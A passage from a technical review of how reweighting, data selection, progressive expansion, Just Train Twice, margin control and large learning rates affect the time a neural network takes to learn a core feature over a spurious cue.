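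The earlier model of a race between memorizing exceptions and learning the core feature shows what this means for learning time. Under squared loss, with the cue always at its best output, balanced weights multiply the core gradient by 1/(4λε). They also make memorization faster by exactly the same factor. Added up over unlimited training, the core gradient is 4λεN/σ² for any choice of weights. (This result is new, as are the numbers that follow.)

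For a core feature with T₀ = 100 and a dataset of 10,000 examples at λ = 0.99, balanced weights reduce the learning time from 2,910 time units to 115. At λ = 0.999, with 10 exceptions, the network never learns the core feature, with or without balanced weights. The cue's best output starts at 0 under balanced weights, but if the network doesn't learn the core feature, it rises back to ρ as the network memorizes the exceptions.

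Discarding majority examples keeps the cue's best output at 0 throughout, but the total core gradient is only 2εN/σ², so the network needs about twice as many exceptions to learn the core feature. Idrissi and colleagues recommend discarding partly because its performance stays stable in long training. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason for its success, showing that discarding majority examples lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails. Discarding examples, unlike weighting them, changes which points determine the margin.

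Regularization can keep importance weights effective for longer. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay and batch normalization restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout did not. The weight decay result fits the explanation, since decay prevents residuals from vanishing, but the effect of the importance weights then depends on how strong the decay is.

### Starting balanced and adding the rest

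Deng and colleagues' method, progressive data expansion, first trains on a small balanced subset and then gradually adds the remaining examples.

The motivation is a theorem about ordinary training. Each input consists of patches in random order, one containing the core feature with strength β_c, one containing the cue with strength β_s, and the rest noise. The network cubes the response of each filter. Let u and v be a filter's alignment with the cue and the core feature. Early in training, and up to logarithmic factors, each update with learning rate η increases

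u by between η·β_s³·(2λ − 1)·u² and η·β_s³·λ·u²

v by between η·β_c³·λ·v² and η·β_c³·v²

The core feature's early growth hardly depends on λ, as in the other models. But the squares make a small advantage decisive, because the alignment that grows faster also accelerates faster. In the paper's synthetic experiment, β_s is 1, β_c is 0.2 and λ is 0.98, so the cue's rate is about 120 times the core feature's. The core alignment grows by less than 1% while the network learns the cue. The theorem covers training only up to that point, so it gives no learning time for the core feature.

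In that experiment, ordinary training on 10,000 examples ended with 0% accuracy on the worst group. Progressive expansion reached 93%, and adding all the remaining data at once after the balanced phase reached 74%. When Deng and colleagues swapped the two strengths, ordinary training learned the core feature at the same λ. The 0% result doesn't prove that ordinary training would never learn the core feature with the original strengths. Given the factor 4λε, the core feature should take roughly 1,500 times as long to learn as the cue, so the run may have been too short, or the network may have memorized the exceptions.

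Deng and colleagues attribute the success of gradual expansion to momentum, which carries over earlier gradients toward the core feature. When they reset the optimizer after the balanced phase on Waterbirds, accuracy fell quickly. But in the synthetic task, resetting it lowered gradual expansion's accuracy by only half a percentage point, and a gradient there loses 99% of its influence within 44 updates at the momentum used. Small residuals probably matter more than momentum. Once the core feature fits the majority examples, those examples contribute little gradient toward the cue, which is gradient starvation in reverse.

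The balanced subset of Waterbirds has only 224 images. Training on it gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%, which rose to 90.3% after expansion, compared with 70.0% for ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ordinary training on the same dataset, so tuning and model selection can matter almost as much as the method.

Deng and colleagues also report training time, measured as the number of epochs until validation performance peaked. On Waterbirds, progressive expansion took 8.9 epochs and group DRO, a method that continually raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, took 92. But progressive expansion used a learning rate a thousand times larger. On CivilComments, where the learning rates were equal, the figures were 2.1 and 3.3, with overlapping error ranges. Both methods favour the rare groups, so the comparison can't measure how much balancing shortens the delay.

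### Finding exceptions through early errors

Balancing requires knowing which examples are exceptions. Just Train Twice (JTT) estimates which ones they are by briefly training one network and collecting the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network with those examples repeated many times.

This works if, at some point in training, the first network has learned only the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem describes such a point. They note that methods like JTT otherwise rely on an assumption without theoretical support.

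Qiu and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring the overlap between the guessed and the true exceptions, dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. JTT and a related method identified the exceptions well when the cue was much easier than the core feature, as in the parity task. They failed on two tasks described earlier, the harder staircase functions and the photographs that pair a cat or dog with a truck or car. In these tasks, networks learned the cue and core feature together, and the overlap stayed below 0.5 however long the first network was trained. Repeating the guessed exceptions did not improve worst-group accuracy, which ended at 42% and 53%.

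Exceptions are harder to guess when they are rare. Suppose the first network misclassifies 90% of exceptions and 10% of majority examples. The overlap between the misclassified examples and the exceptions is then 0.47 at λ = 0.9 but only 0.08 at λ = 0.99, because the misclassified majority examples then far outnumber the exceptions.

But poor guesses may not fully explain the failure. With these error rates at λ = 0.9, repeating every error 20 times would still raise the exceptions to 41% of the training weight, close to balance. The fixed datasets used in both tasks may also be a problem, since in the race model no choice of weights increases the total core gradient. Repeating the true exceptions instead of the guessed ones would show which problem matters more. These experiments measured final accuracy, not learning time.

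Fazla and Hashemi's memorization-guided method, published in June 2026, addresses the mixing of cue and core feature. It trains a first network to rely on the cue by giving more weight to the examples the network already fits well. A second network then learns what the first one leaves unexplained. The method scores each example by its average loss during training in each network, which takes little compute and gives an estimate of memorization. It keeps examples with a high loss in the first network, which are probably exceptions, and uses the second score to add majority examples until the subset reaches 10% of the dataset. An ordinary network then trains on this subset.

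The results for coloured digits at λ = 0.995 help separate the effect of the number of exceptions from the effect of their proportion. All three runs in the table used class balancing.

| Training set | Agreement λ | Exceptions kept | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.995 | all | 56.6% |
| Random 10% | about 0.995 | about a tenth | 1.8% |
| Selected 10% | 0.95 at best | at most all | 83.4% |

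Removing exceptions along with other examples severely reduced accuracy, while removing mainly majority examples improved it substantially, even though this added no exceptions. If the selection kept every exception, the predicted slowdown fell from 50 to about 5. The improvement is among the better evidence that the proportion of exceptions matters, though again only for final accuracy. Which majority examples were kept may also have helped, since random group-balanced subsets of the same size averaged 71.7%, with large variation between runs.

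On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9%. Fazla and Hashemi did not test it on staircase functions, where even a network designed to follow the cue might learn part of the core feature.

### Changing the loss or the step size

Some interventions change neither the data nor the weights of the examples. Puli and colleagues proposed *margin control*, a group of loss functions that discourage very large margins and favour equal margins on all examples. In the two-input linear model, majority and minority examples can have equal margins only if the cue's weight is zero. Puli and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for their own linear task and reported better accuracy on image and text datasets, but they did not measure how learning time depends on λ.

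Margin control should not remove the slowdown in online training. If logistic loss is combined with any penalty that depends only on the size of the output, the penalty weakens the pull of a majority example and strengthens that of a minority example by the same amount, so the two pulls still add up to 1. When the cue reaches its new, smaller best output, the pulls are again ε and λ, and the core gradient is again 2λε. This derivation is new. The penalty can shorten the later phase, in which the cue's share of the output shrinks, because it stops the cue from keeping a large weight while the core weight slowly grows.

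*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that raising the learning rate also improves accuracy on balanced test data, across several architectures and datasets. The proposed explanation is that large steps quickly make the network's outputs large, so it misclassifies exceptions with high confidence. The paper proves that if a network follows the cue and its outputs grow by a factor k, the ratio of the loss on exceptions to the loss on majority examples can grow exponentially in k. In the experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the training loss that came from exceptions.

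In the XOR model, the gradient toward the core feature weakens further when the cue overshoots its best output, even though the contradicting examples then make up a larger share of the loss. At λ = 0.99, raising the cue's output from its best value of 4.6 to 10 reduces the total core gradient from about 0.02 to 0.01. The net push on the cue changes from zero to about −0.01, so overconfidence helps mainly by weakening the cue. This is similar to the paper's interpretation that large updates repeatedly disrupt the part of the network that relies on the cue.

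These networks trained until they fitted all their training data, so large steps may also have helped them learn the core feature before they memorized the exceptions. The paper tracks how much a network relies on each feature during training but doesn't report how long it takes to reach a fixed threshold. Each synthetic or semi-synthetic dataset had a single minority fraction, either 10% or 2.5%. These experiments therefore can't show whether a larger learning rate would shorten the delay by the same factor at every λ or change how the delay grows with 1/ε.
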